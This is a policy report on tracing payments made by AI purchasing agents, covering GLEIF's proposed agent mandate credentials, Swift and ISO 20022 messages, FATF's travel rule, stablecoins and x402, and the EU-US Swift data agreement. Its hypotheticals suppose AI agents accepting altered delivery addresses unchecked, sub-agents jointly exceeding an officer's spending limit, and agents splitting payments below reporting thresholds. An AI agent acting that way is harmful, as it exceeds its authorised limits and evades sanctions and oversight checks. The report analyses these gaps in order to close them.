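3. The manufacturer's chief financial officer receives a credential for that role. For less formal roles, such as a purchasing manager, the company can define its own.
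4. The officer signs a credential for the purchasing agent. This last step is GLEIF's new proposal.

The Singapore supplier's software could check the chain from the bottom. It would confirm that the agent's key signed the order, that the officer authorised the agent, that the officer holds the role at the manufacturer, and that a qualified issuer vouched for the manufacturer. The chain ends at GLEIF, whose identifier the software already has. The supplier wouldn't need an earlier relationship with the manufacturer or an account on the same platform.

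Keys get lost or stolen, so each identifier comes with a signed history of the keys that have controlled it. The holder can replace a key and keep the identifier. The history should also let an investigator in October see which key was valid in March.

The chain brings back some of the privacy problem that the LEI avoids by identifying a company, whose name is public. An officer's credential identifies a person, so data protection law applies to it.

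### The proposed Agent Mandate Credential

GLEIF's working paper of September 2026 calls the agent's credential an Agent Mandate Credential. It would state what kinds of action the agent may take, up to what amount, with which counterparties and during what period. It is similar to the retail payment mandates covered in a later section, but the agent's authority comes from a company and its officers instead of a shopper. The agent's identifier would be created under the officer's own, so the two would be linked from the start.

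The design is unfinished. In one part of the paper, the credential identifies the agent and a second, linked credential holds its permissions. In the annex, a single credential does both. GLEIF acknowledges that somebody still has to define the fields and the rules for checking them, and that payment companies would need a standard way to receive the credentials before the idea could spread.

#### Delegation to other agents

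A purchasing agent may hand part of its work to other agents, such as one that compares prices and one that arranges shipping. The officer who signs the mandate could include limits on this delegation, and each party that dealt with a sub-agent would check them. For example, an agent with a limit of $50,000 might be allowed to appoint sub-agents with limits of $5,000, which could not appoint sub-agents of their own.

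Checking each sub-agent separately isn't enough. If the agent appoints twenty sub-agents, each within its own limit, together they can spend $100,000, twice what the officer allowed. Somebody has to keep a running total, and if the sub-agents use different banks or payment systems, no single bank or system has a record of all the spending. GLEIF hasn't settled whether an agent should be able to pass on its authority at all. The alternative is for an authorised person to give every agent its own mandate, which is easier to audit but slow if a company creates hundreds of short-lived agents a day.

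#### Revocation

To withdraw a mandate, the officer would record the revocation in a signed log that others can consult, without needing an outside certificate authority to act. Anyone who receives an instruction from the agent is supposed to check that log, and the logs for the credentials higher up the chain, before relying on the mandate. If the officer left the company and lost the role credential, the agents the officer had authorised should also stop working until a successor signed new mandates.

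GLEIF estimates that software can verify a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond if it has stored copies of the key and revocation records, but that fetching them all afresh takes several seconds. For 28 million consumer payments a day, verification would occupy less than one server with stored copies and thousands with fresh ones. A payment company with that volume would have to rely on stored copies. If it refreshed them every ten minutes, an agent could keep spending for up to ten minutes after the officer had revoked its mandate.

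A bank could check everything afresh for a $48,000 order, since a few seconds' delay hardly matters. For an audit trail, a record of the check matters more. If the officer revoked the mandate on the afternoon of the purchase, then to decide who was at fault, the US authority would need to know what the bank checked and how old its information was. GLEIF lists the design of such a record as future work and warns that it shouldn't become a means of surveillance.

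#### Checks at the moment of payment

A mandate signed in January can't contain the name of a company that the United States adds to its sanctions list in March. The officer could reissue the mandate after every change, but sanctions lists change often and a large company may have thousands of agents. Marija Vlajković of the World Bank, who took part in the workshop behind the paper, suggested putting authority, which is fairly stable, in the credential and checking policy, which changes, when the agent acts. The table applies this approach to the purchasing agent, with invented figures.

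| Subject | Fixed when the officer signs | Checked when the agent tries to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The agent may buy components for the manufacturer | Whether every credential in the chain is still valid |
| Amount | $50,000 per order, $200,000 a month | How much of the monthly limit is left |
| Counterparty | Suppliers on the approved list | Whether the supplier is now under sanctions |
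| Period | January to June | Today's date |

A program called a policy engine would make these checks. GLEIF names five candidates to run it: the buyer's bank, the payment system, an identity provider, a specialised start-up and the buyer itself. The choice matters to a supervisor because whoever runs the engine will hold the record of why a payment went through. A bank already keeps sanctions records under supervision. A manufacturer that runs its own engine may have no duty to keep such records, and it would be checking itself. With stablecoins there may be no regulated intermediary to run the engine.

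### The supplier-payment pilot

The working paper outlines a pilot for cross-border payments to suppliers, which is still only a concept and has no results. In the plan, an agent receives an invoice, compares it with the purchase order and confirms that the goods have arrived. It then prepares a payment and submits it with its credentials. A policy engine checks the mandate, the sanctions lists, the list of approved suppliers and the spending limits. If these checks pass, the payment system sends the money and the software stores a signed record of the steps.

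The pilot's design would have helped in some ways with the purchase of components. The agent found the Singapore supplier itself, so it probably wasn't on the approved list, and the engine would have held the payment until somebody at the manufacturer had reviewed it. An outsider running an agent in the manufacturer's name would have had no valid credentials. Seven months later, the signed record would also show which officer had authorised the agent and what limits were in force.

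The design would have done much less about the delivery address, because it starts with the invoice, after the negotiation. If the purchasing agent had already written the new address into the purchase order, the order, invoice and delivery confirmation would all agree, and the payment would pass with a complete set of signatures.

The plan also excludes chains of agents that delegate to one another, which are the part of the proposal that most needs a trial. The narrow scope is sensible for a first test, since companies already have purchase orders and approval limits for supplier payments. A successful trial would show that the credentials work for one agent with one officer above it.

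### Does an agent need an identity of its own?

The credentials described so far show whose authority an agent used. Some specialists think that each agent also needs a lasting identity, separate from its owner's. According to GLEIF's summary, for example, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards, recommends that agents have their own identities and credentials, distinct from those of users and devices.

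In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue on security grounds that companies should manage every machine identity (agents, service accounts and access keys) from creation to retirement. They put the number of these identities at more than 80 for every human one. They also argue that agents can pick up access rights over time, and that a series of individually permitted steps can add up to something nobody approved. A company that checks each step separately will miss this, so it needs a way to link the same agent's actions on different days.

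GLEIF leans the other way, because it isn't clear what "the same agent" means. The purchasing agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and perhaps several sub-agents. The model provider may replace the model overnight, and the manufacturer may then add a shipping tool and rewrite the instructions. If the agent keeps one identity through these changes, an investigator can learn little from that identity about how the software behaved in March, but if every change creates a new identity, none of them lasts. GLEIF argues that a universal standard could take a long time to agree on, and that companies can already usefully prove who gave an agent its powers and what those powers were.

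GLEIF's argument seems right for deciding who is responsible. A sanctions office can fine a manufacturer but not its software. Giving each agent a lasting identity also does little against a dishonest operator unless something ties the agents to the same company, because the operator can discard an agent with a bad record and start a new one.

To find a common cause, however, a supervisor needs to know which model version each agent uses as well as who authorised it. Suppose a provider updates its model on 10 March and the agents of forty companies begin to accept changed delivery addresses without checking them. Each agent has a valid mandate from a different company, so a supervisor who sees only the mandates has forty apparently unrelated cases. If the records also include the model version, the supervisor can easily see that all forty agents use the updated model.

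The two sides are closer than they first appear. GLEIF's design gives every agent an identifier, and in its paper GLEIF favours keeping that identifier stable and recording changes separately. Thomas Hardjono of MIT described a similar arrangement at the workshop, with the fixed parts anchored to a legal entity. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether the agent's identity should exist independently of the company that authorised it. Supervisors probably don't need it to. Under the EU's algorithm codes, a firm can already name its own software under its own LEI, and the same report could add the model and its version.

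The changes can be recorded in an ordinary log, with only the log's hash put into the credential. GLEIF considers this the option that takes the least work to check of the three, though it depends on whoever stores the log. None of the options solves the harder problem of proving that the software running at the moment of purchase was the version the officer had approved, since a log can list version 4.2 while the server runs 4.3.

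### Who falls outside the system

Private individuals can't get an LEI unless they act in a business capacity. EU transaction reports identify people by their national identification number or, failing that, by a code built from their name and date of birth. These identifiers are personal data, and unlike LEIs they can't go into a public database. Since most agent purchases are still consumer shopping, the LEI can usually identify the shop but not the customer.

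GLEIF has a partly financial stake in its own proposal. It is a non-profit foundation, but its income comes mainly from fees that LEI issuers pay, and a vLEI for every company that uses agents would require many more LEIs. Several contributors to the working paper work for companies whose products it presents as examples, including the payment protocol Curvy and the security firm Terminal 3. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, and the paper acknowledges many unsolved problems. But its claim that the system is ready for transactions between businesses is based on estimates of computing cost, and the pilot that would test this claim hasn't taken place.

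Shell companies are a more basic problem. An LEI issuer checks that a company is registered, but not whether it has staff, premises or any real business, so a shell company can pass. The sanctioned buyer in the hypothetical case could register a new company, obtain an LEI for it within days and give its agent a chain of valid credentials. The LEI would then lead the US authority to a registered address and perhaps to a director who is paid to sign documents. To find out who controls the company, the authority would have to ask a business that had checked this customer more closely, most likely its bank.

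## Swift messages and the rule that payer details travel with the money

Banks usually check their customers more closely than LEI issuers do, and they send some of what they know with each payment. Across borders they mostly do this through Swift, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries messages between more than 11,000 banks and other institutions. When a German bank asks a US bank to pay somebody, Swift delivers the request but doesn't hold or move the money. The banks move it by changing the balances in their own books.

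### The messages behind one payment

In the bank variant of the hypothetical purchase, the manufacturer's bank in Germany keeps a dollar account at a US correspondent bank. If the supplier's bank in Singapore also has an account there, the $48,000 payment could produce the messages below. The codes come from ISO 20022, the message standard most banks on Swift now use.

| Message | From | To | Main contents |
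|---|---|---|---|
| Payment instruction (pain.001) | Manufacturer's purchasing agent | German bank | Account to debit, supplier's name and account, amount, invoice number |
| Customer credit transfer (pacs.008) | German bank | US correspondent bank | Names, addresses and accounts of both companies, amount, invoice number, tracking reference |
| Customer credit transfer (pacs.008) | US correspondent bank | Singapore bank | The same details, with the US bank as sender |
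| Confirmation | Singapore bank | Swift's tracker | Tracking reference, amount credited, time |
| Credit notification (camt.054) | Singapore bank | Supplier | Payer, amount, invoice number |

When the US bank receives the transfer, it checks the names in it against US sanctions lists. It then lowers the German bank's balance by $48,000 and raises the Singapore bank's by the same amount, less any fee. If the two foreign banks had accounts at different US banks, a US clearing system would have to move the dollars between those US banks, which would add messages.

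A bank can also send the details and the money by separate routes. The German bank would send the pacs.008 straight to Singapore and use another message, the pacs.009, to move the dollars through the US bank. Until 2009, banks didn't have to name the customers in the older equivalent of the pacs.009, so a US bank could handle a payment without learning whose it was. Now they have to repeat the customers' details in the pacs.009.

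The US bank still depends on what the sender writes. BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking US sanctions and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. Its staff had left the names of sanctioned clients out of payment messages to US banks.

### One reference for the whole journey

Since November 2018, Swift has required customer payments to carry a unique end-to-end transaction reference (UETR), a 36-character code that the first bank normally creates and every later bank must pass on unchanged. Banks report their progress to Swift's tracker under this code, and the last bank must confirm when it has credited the money. Nick Kerigan, a Swift manager interviewed in FF News' *New SWIFT, New Tricks*, says the service gives people more certainty about where a payment is at any stage. Before the tracker existed, a bank looking for a missing payment had to ask each bank along the route in turn.

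Investigators can easily match the banks' records of a payment by its UETR, which is the same at all three banks even though they are in three countries and have three different supervisors. The CAT's software, by contrast, has to rebuild a chain from identifiers that change at every firm. A US authority that finds the payment at the correspondent bank can quote the UETR when it asks Germany or Singapore for help.

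But the purchasing agent's log records an order, not a payment, so it contains the UETR only if somebody adds it. ISO 20022 allows the manufacturer's software to create the UETR when it sends the payment instruction, and the software could then write the code into the log. Otherwise the manufacturer has to get the code from its bank. Swift supplies tracking services that banks can offer to companies under the banks' own brands, according to Electronic Payments International.

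Batched payments are harder to trace. If an agent sends its bank 300 payments in one file, the bank may split the file into 300 separate messages that don't include the batch's identifying number. Australian Payments Plus, which runs Australia's instant payment system, has asked for a field to carry that number. Its request is in Swift's *Payments Maintenance 2026/2027*, a collection of proposed changes to the ISO 20022 payment messages. The request is about salary files, but the same field would let an investigator see that one decision by an agent had produced all 300 payments.

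### Labelled fields instead of free text

For decades, banks sent customer payments in a format called MT103, which had four lines of 35 characters for a name and address. Banks could fill those lines in almost any order, so screening software had no reliable way to identify what each word referred to. A payment to somebody on Havana Street in Denver could therefore raise an alert about Cuba.

ISO 20022 gives each piece of information its own labelled field, including the street, town, country, invoice numbers and a code for the payment's general purpose. A bank can add a company's LEI. It can also name an "ultimate debtor", the party whose debt the payment settles, which helps when a parent company pays a subsidiary's bill.

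Swift retired the MT103 on 22 November 2025, according to *ISO 20022 November 2026 Deadline*, a guide by the payment company Tazapay. The next step was to end fully unstructured addresses on 14 November 2026. After that date, banks would have to put at least the town and country in separate fields or risk having their payments rejected.

That step didn't happen on time. By Swift's count, 61.2% of payments in April 2026 still had an unstructured address for the payer. On 27 August, Swift (2026) postponed all the payment message changes it had planned for November, because large parts of the industry in every region weren't ready. Payment Expert (2026) reported that the Bank of England also postponed its November release. Swift promised an update on the timetable by December.

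More than 98% of payment instructions on Swift now use the ISO 20022 format, but a bank can still put an old free-text address into a new message, and in April most did. Investigators who begin work in late 2026 may therefore still have to search a line of text for the supplier's town.

### What must travel with a payment

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, sets the global standards against money laundering. Under its Recommendation 16, countries should require banks to send basic details about the payer and payee with a payment. The earliest version dates from October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September. People often call it the travel rule, particularly when it applies to crypto firms.

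In June 2025, FATF revised the recommendation. FATF's *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation* lists what a cross-border payment will have to carry. Countries may set a threshold of up to $1,000 (or €1,000), above which the full list applies:

| Information | Payer | Payee |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Required | Required |
| Account number | Required | Required |
| Address | Postal address, or town and country if there is no standard address | Town and country |
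| Date of birth | Required for individuals | Not required |
| Company identifier | Bank-style business code (BIC), LEI or official number, if the company has one | The same |
| Does the payer's bank have to verify it? | Yes | No |

Below the threshold, names and account numbers are enough, and the bank doesn't have to verify them unless it suspects a crime. If there is no account, a unique reference replaces the account number. FATF says this reference can't consist only of a date and an amount, because it has to lead to the full customer and transaction records. An agent's log that identifies a purchase only by time and price would fail this test.

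FATF encourages banks to use the LEI but doesn't require it. If the German manufacturer has no LEI, its bank could send the company's tax number instead. That would identify the company just as precisely, but an investigator in Washington probably couldn't look the number up in a public database.

The revision also requires the payee's bank to check for payments that have gone to the wrong party, for example by comparing the name in the message with the name on the account. The check would help if a fraudster tricked a purchasing agent into paying a stranger's account under the supplier's name.

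FATF (2025) also clarified that the payment chain begins at the financial institution that receives the customer's instruction. A licensed payment company that runs an agent for its customers might therefore be responsible for the information at the start of the chain, but a software company that supplies the agent and never handles payments probably wouldn't be.

#### Dates and exceptions

FATF expects countries to apply all of this by the end of 2030. Its changes normally take effect at once, according to CGAP's *The FATF’s Revised Travel Rule*. FATF can't make law, so the revision binds a country's banks only after that country adopts it, as Mayer Brown's *FATF Revises AML Standards For Certain Funds Transfers* (2025) points out. The consultation on the guidance closed on 21 August 2026.

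Privacy was one of the main objections. Vixio's *FATF Revises Payment Transparency Proposals Following Industry Consultation* reports that some banks and other respondents warned FATF that data protection law might forbid them to send details such as a date of birth abroad. The final rule calls for the payer's date of birth but not the payee's. The issue hardly arises for the $48,000 order because both parties are companies.

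Two exceptions matter more for AI agents. The first exempts card purchases of goods and services from most of the rule, so only the card number has to accompany the payment. Most agent payments are for consumer shopping, and Visa and Mastercard handle much of it, so the full rule won't cover many of the payments that agents make now. The second treats payments within the European Economic Area as domestic. If the supplier had been in France instead of Singapore, an account number or a reference would have been enough, as long as the payer's bank could supply the rest within three business days.

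### What a payment message leaves out

A fully completed payment message for the components would name the manufacturer, the supplier, their accounts and their banks. It would also include the invoice number, 7731, and a code for a purchase of goods. Like a CAT report, it would look the same whether an agent or a person had entered it.

In ISO 20022 messages, "agent" means a bank. The "debtor agent" is the payer's bank and the "creditor agent" is the payee's. The closest thing to a field for an AI agent is the "initiating party", meant for somebody who submits payments on the payer's behalf, such as a group's head office. If a payment company ran the purchasing agent, it could enter its own name there, and an investigator would learn who was likely to have the logs. But the field is for a person or organisation, so it wouldn't identify the software or its limits.

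Neither Swift nor FATF appears to require any data about AI agents yet. The change requests that Swift has collected mostly concern older gaps. The European Payments Council wants to let banks send a date of birth without a place of birth, to match the new FATF rule, and Brazil's central bank wants longer name fields. Any of these changes would come in new versions of the messages, which are due in spring 2027 and which banks then have to adopt.

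ISO 20022 already has messages for direct-debit mandates and similar standing permissions. Banks can use them to set up, amend, suspend or cancel a mandate, and Brazil's Automatic Pix service uses several of them for recurring payments. An agent's mandate would need more fields, but these messages might be a reasonable place to start.

Companies could also act without waiting for a new field. The manufacturer could put a hash of the agent's mandate into the free-text line for payment details, which holds 140 characters. A common type of hash takes 64. But each company would do it in its own way. Banks already have this problem when they split a large currency payment and write something like "payment 1 of 3" in the free text. They don't all do this the same way, so the recipient may fail to match the parts and send the money back. An association of large currency-trading banks has asked for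 proper fields instead.

Even a mandate in the message wouldn't explain why the agent accepted a new delivery address, because banks don't see the negotiation.

### Crypto firms and self-held wallets

FATF extended its standards to crypto firms in 2018 and 2019. When a customer sends stablecoins from one exchange to another, the exchanges have to pass on the names of both customers. They send the names to each other outside the blockchain, so the public record of a transfer is separate from the private record of who made it.

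By mid-2026, 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered the question (83%) had passed a law requiring payer details to travel with the money, up from 73% a year earlier (FATF, 2026). The percentage rose partly because fewer jurisdictions answered. The number with a law rose from 85 to 91, while the number that answered fell from 117 to 109. Of the 91 with a law, 55 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action under the rule. An exchange that sends the required details may therefore be sending them to an exchange that has never had to show it can receive them.

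The rule also has a wider gap, because it puts duties on firms and a person or company can hold stablecoins without going through one. They need only a private key and some software, together known as a self-held (or "unhosted") wallet. If the manufacturer and the supplier both used self-held wallets, no firm would be able to collect their names. AI agents may use such wallets a lot, since software can create one in a moment without opening an account.

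Stablecoins made up 84% of illicit crypto transactions in 2025, according to a FATF report cited in Starr (2026). They also account for much of the lawful use of crypto, so this figure doesn't show that they are riskier than other tokens.

Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at any address, including a self-held wallet, which gives supervisors a tool they lack with cash. FATF reports that one issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to a Cambodian financial group that had laundered at least $4 billion. The group responded by launching its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. Freezing therefore works only while criminals prefer coins from issuers that cooperate. They have had good reason to, because coins from obscure issuers are harder to spend.

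### Paying for a web request with x402

The web has had a code for "payment required", number 402, since the 1990s, but hardly anyone used it. In May 2025, the crypto exchange Coinbase released x402, a protocol that puts the code to work so that software can pay for a single web request. Suppose the purchasing agent wants a freight quote that costs two cents:

1. The agent requests the quote from the freight company's website.
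2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the stablecoin it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent's software signs a payment for that amount and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. A service called a facilitator checks the signature and submits the payment to the blockchain. The seller can also do this itself.
5. The server sends the quote and the identifier of the payment on the blockchain.

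The agent doesn't need to open an account with the seller or give a name. Only the two companies' own logs can show what the agent bought, because the blockchain entry doesn't. If the freight company stores the payment's identifier next to the request, an investigator can match the two records more exactly than most invoices allow. Without the identifier, the investigator has to pick out one two-cent payment among thousands of others.

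Thresholds are almost meaningless for payments this small. An agent that made 5,000 two-cent payments a day would spend $36,500 in a year without any payment coming near the $1,000 threshold. Most of these would be harmless purchases of data, but an agent could also split the $48,000 for the components into 49 payments of less than $1,000 with almost no extra effort.

Removing the threshold would only partly help. Since the end of 2024, the European Union has required crypto firms to send customer details with transfers of any size. That is feasible when the firm already knows its customer, but for a two-cent payment between strangers, collecting and checking a name would cost far more than the payment. With self-held wallets, there may be no firm to do the checking. It isn't clear that a facilitator would count as such a firm under FATF's definition, since it passes on a signed payment without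 holding the tokens.

A rule that required identifying the payer once its total payments for a month passed some limit would be more sensible. Somebody would have to keep the total, though, and an agent that used a new address for each purchase would look like many small customers.

The larger payment companies may eventually be able to do this. GLEIF cites public reports from June 2026 that Stripe, Visa and Mastercard are working on a joint stablecoin platform, and notes that this raises concerns about concentration. Concentration would have an advantage for supervisors, because a few regulated companies would see most of the payments.

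### Are public ledgers easier to trace than banks?

Defenders of public blockchains argue that supervisors are worrying about the wrong system. An authority following money through banks has to ask each bank in turn, and a foreign bank may take months to answer, or may refuse. On a public blockchain, an investigator can follow a payment from address to address in an afternoon, across any number of borders and without anyone's permission. Nobody can delete the record or leave a transfer out of it, the way BNP Paribas's staff left names out of payment messages.

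The Bitfinex case supports the argument for keeping payment records on a public ledger. In 2016, a hacker stole about 120,000 bitcoins from the exchange. The coins stayed visible on the ledger, and in February 2022 US authorities seized more than 94,000 of them, then worth about $3.6 billion. Few banks would still have had complete records after so long. But investigators also needed records that weren't on the ledger. Account records from exchanges helped them identify the hacker and his wife, and they found the keys to the stolen coins in a file in his cloud storage.

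The defenders seem to be right about following money, but less so about identifying people, because an investigator still needs a firm that can link an address to a name. The trail can also break. An exchange pools its customers' tokens, so when the supplier deposits its 48,000 tokens there, outside observers lose track of them. Other services deliberately mix many users' tokens, or move value from one blockchain to another. Some payment systems settle thousands of small payments as one transfer, so the individual payments never appear on the ledger.

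Agents may also remove some of the clues that investigators use now. An address normally needs a little of the blockchain's own currency to pay the fee for moving tokens, and whoever supplied that currency is often connected to the address's owner. FATF warns of services that hide this link. With x402, the facilitator usually pays the fee for all its users, so the clue disappears even when no one is trying to hide it. But an agent's new addresses still need stablecoins, and if these all come from the manufacturer's main address, investigators can easily see the connection.

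If the manufacturer resold the components, the sanctioned buyer must have paid for them somehow, and that payment might be more useful to the US authority than the one for the original purchase. If the buyer paid on a public ledger, the authority could look through every payment to the manufacturer's known addresses, including any from an address already linked to the buyer. If the buyer paid in euros through a bank, the payment might never have passed through the United States, and the authority would need records from Germany or Swift.

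## The EU-US agreement on searching Swift data for terrorist finance

Swift keeps copies of the messages it carries, so an authority that can search them doesn't have to ask each bank along a payment's route. The US Treasury has been able to search them since 2001 through its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP). The Council of the EU's *Agreement between the European Union and the United States of America* (2010) sets the conditions for searching messages that Swift stores in Europe.

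Every search must concern terrorism or its financing. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which approves each request to Swift, also enforces US sanctions. But it couldn't use the data to look for the sanctioned buyer of the German manufacturer's components unless it had reason to link that buyer to terrorism.

### Subpoenas, disclosure and a rejected deal

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began sending Swift subpoenas, which it could issue without a judge's approval. Swift is Belgian, but until the end of 2009 it stored all the relevant messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). The message for a payment from Madrid to Milan was therefore also stored in the United States, where the Treasury could demand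 it without asking any European authority.

The New York Times revealed the program on 23 June 2006, according to the Investigative Project on Terrorism's *EU extends terrorist financing cooperation*. That September, Belgium's privacy commission found that Swift had broken Belgian data protection law. The joint body of Europe's data protection authorities reached a similar conclusion in November and held the banks that used Swift partly responsible. Swift could not have refused the subpoenas without breaking US law.

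The Treasury first gave the EU written limits on its use of Swift data in 2007. According to the European Commission (2010), the Treasury would use the data only against terrorism, search only where it already had evidence of a link to terrorism, and delete the data after a certain period. The Commission could also appoint an "eminent European person" to check compliance, and it chose Jean-Louis Bruguière, a French judge who had investigated terrorism cases.

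On 1 January 2010, Swift split its storage into a European zone and a US zone, so messages between European banks stayed in Europe, beyond the reach of a US subpoena. EU governments had prepared for this with a nine-month interim deal, which ministers approved on 30 November 2009. The next day the Lisbon Treaty came into force and gave the European Parliament a veto over such agreements. Parliament rejected the interim deal on 11 February 2010, by 378 votes to 196, and later that month the governments told the United States that they were ending its provisional application, according to Parltrack's *EU/USA agreement*.

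A revised version required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each request, and it let the Commission appoint an overseer inside the Treasury. Parliament consented on 8 July 2010, and the agreement took effect on 1 August.

### From request to lead

The European Commission describes the procedure in enough detail to follow one request through it:

1. The Treasury writes a request to Swift, normally once a month and covering four weeks of messages. It specifies types of message and regions, and has to explain why it needs them and keep the request as narrow as possible. It can't ask for data from the Single Euro Payments Area, the common scheme for euro transfers and direct debits.
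2. The Treasury sends Europol a copy with supporting documents, 136 pages on average. Europol's staff check whether the request meets the agreement's conditions, and its data protection officer gives an opinion. This takes about two days.
3. If Europol approves, Swift must send the data. The Treasury stores them in a database that it doesn't connect to any other. Europol never sees the data.
4. A Treasury analyst who wants to search the database has to enter the evidence that links the subject to terrorism. The software won't run a search without it.
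5. Overseers review the search, either as it happens or afterwards, and can block it. Swift appoints three of them full-time and the Commission appoints another. The Treasury can't pass on any results until they have finished.
6. The Treasury sends relevant results to European authorities, either on its own initiative or because Europol or a national authority has asked for a search.

The Treasury has to delete messages within five years of receiving them, unless an analyst has extracted them in a search. It may keep extracted messages for as long as necessary for a specific investigation or prosecution. Independent auditors hired by Swift watch the deletions. In September 2020, the Treasury found that it had accidentally kept a copy of some old data after moving files to new storage. Analysts couldn't have searched the copy, and the Treasury deleted it a week later with the auditors present.

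Europe receives a "lead", a summary of one transaction. Police can follow it up but can't present it in a criminal trial. To prove the payment in court, they have to obtain the record again, for example from the bank.

### Three years of searches

The most recent joint review appears to be the sixth, which covers December 2018 to November 2021.

| Activity | Number |
|---|---|
| Treasury requests to Swift | 33 |
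| Searches by Treasury analysts | 29,807 |
| Searches that overseers queried | 697 |
| Searches that overseers blocked | 114 |
| European requests for a search | 508 |
| Leads the Treasury sent in reply | 47,845 |
| Leads it sent on its own initiative | 10,884 |
| Reports it sent to countries outside the EU | 132 |

The overseers blocked about one search in 260, each time because the search terms were too broad. Analysts who know that somebody will read every search probably write careful ones, but lenient overseers would also block few searches, so the low rate doesn't show how strict the oversight is. The Treasury couldn't process 44 of the 508 European requests because they needed more information to show a link to terrorism, which suggests that the terrorism test is enforced to some extent.

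Of the remaining 464 requests, 262 produced leads and 202 produced nothing. The Treasury points out that an empty result can also help, since it may mean a suspect has stopped using banks.

The number of leads is a poor measure of usefulness. Each lead is one transaction, so a suspect who made 500 transfers can generate 500 leads. The 262 successful replies contained 183 leads on average, and it isn't clear how many of those leads mattered to a case. Europol passed on feedback about significant leads for only 15 replies, and the Treasury says it can't track whether leads later produced evidence for a court.

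The review does include examples. The data played an important role in investigating the terrorist attack in Vienna, for instance, and the Treasury showed the European team ten more cases in classified form. These cases are some evidence that the program is useful. But the authorities that run or use the program supplied them, and nobody seems to have estimated how many of the cases would have been solved through ordinary requests to banks.

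The review is somewhat better evidence on compliance. In the second review, the European Commission (2012) reported that the team hadn't carried out any checks based on log files. Ten years later, the team had access to all the search logs, picked 20 of almost 30,000 searches at random and found no violations. But if one search in ten had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would still have contained no violations about 12% of the time. Most of the assurance has to come from the overseers, who looked at every search.

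### Bulk transfer, redress and secrecy

Critics object most to the transfer itself. A Europol document from the civil liberties group Statewatch (2012) describes the data as "bulk data". The Treasury receives the payment messages of many people who are under no suspicion and stores them in the United States for up to five years.

The Commission and the Treasury reply that analysts see only the small proportion of messages that match a justified search. They also cite efforts to narrow the requests. After its evaluation for 2019 and 2020, the Treasury recommended removing two message types and three jurisdictions of little value, though it also recommended adding three other jurisdictions because of violent extremists there. Their reply addresses the fear that officials browse through people's payments well, but it doesn't address the objection to copying the data.

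Analysts close most messages within a few seconds of opening them, but those messages then count as extracted, so the five-year limit no longer applies. The European team received no assurance that the Treasury would ever delete these messages. The Treasury said it was developing software to return unused messages to the main database, where the limit would apply again.

The agreement lets anyone ask, through a national data protection authority, whether the Treasury has respected their rights. The answer doesn't reveal whether the Treasury has their data. The Treasury argues that anything more would warn suspects, which is reasonable, but such a limited answer gives people little reason to ask. The Treasury received no such requests during the review period, and nobody had ever brought a claim for redress in the United States. The European team wrote that it couldn't assess how well the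 access procedure worked because nobody had used it. A few lines later it wrote, without any evidence, that the procedures "appear to function satisfactorily".

The requests to Swift are secret, and so is the number of messages Swift sends. The Treasury says that detailed figures would reveal which regions and message types it watches, and that terrorists would then avoid those regions and message types. Outsiders therefore have to trust Europol's check. Europol approved all the early requests, but the body that then supervised its data protection reported in March 2011 that they were too vague to verify properly. In 2014 the European Ombudsman had to close an inquiry into the secrecy of a later inspection report because the United States wouldn't let her read the report.

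Between 2018 and 2021, Europol approved all 33 requests without asking for further information. The European Commission attributes this to better paperwork, and the Treasury had expanded its documents at Europol's request. But almost half of the leads from all searches go to Europol, so it has an interest in keeping the data coming. The Commission defends the arrangement by arguing that a police agency has the knowledge to judge what a terrorism investigation needs. A court or a data protection authority would have less of a conflict of interest, but it might be less able to tell whether a claimed threat was real.

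### The Snowden disclosures and the European alternative

In 2013, press reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), suggested that the agency was tapping Swift's data directly, which would have bypassed Europol and the overseers. In October the European Parliament voted narrowly to call for the agreement's suspension and for a "full on-site technical investigation", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Parliament cannot suspend the agreement, and the Commission declined to do so after receiving assurances from the US government (Finextra, *EU to maintain bank data sharing deal with US government following assurances*).

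For the 2022 review, the Treasury repeated the main assurance that, since August 2010, the US government had not collected payment messages "from the Designated Provider in the European Union" (Swift) except under the agreement. That wording doesn't rule out collecting messages somewhere else. In 2017, leaked files suggested that the NSA had broken into EastNets, a company in Dubai that connects banks to Swift, though EastNets denied it.

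Parliament had also wanted Europe to search the data itself and send only the results to the United States. The agreement commits the United States to help if the EU builds such a system. In a 2013 assessment, the European Commission compared possible designs and their costs and concluded that the case for proposing one was not clear. A European system would have needed its own large database of payments and its own safeguards. It would have ended the bulk transfers that critics objected to most, but European governments were already receiving leads from a system the United States ran and paid for.

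### US privacy oversight since January 2025

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency that examines counter-terrorism programs, spent three years reviewing the TFTP. In November 2020 it found that the program was valuable and appropriately protected privacy. Its staff made four recommendations, including better written guidance for analysts. The European reviewers noted in 2022 that the board oversaw the program.

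In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the three Democratic members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, had refused a request to resign within two days, and they sued. The board now had too few members to open new investigations, and Sorel, Pimpie and colleagues complained about this to the Commission in *Suspension of US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board investigations* (2025). In May 2025, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful and ordered the two members' reinstatement (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, then put that ruling on hold, so the two stayed off the board.

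On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission, that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). In mid-November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) still argued that the appeals court should side with the board's former members. Days later, that court heard arguments about removals from two small government boards, apparently including this one (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

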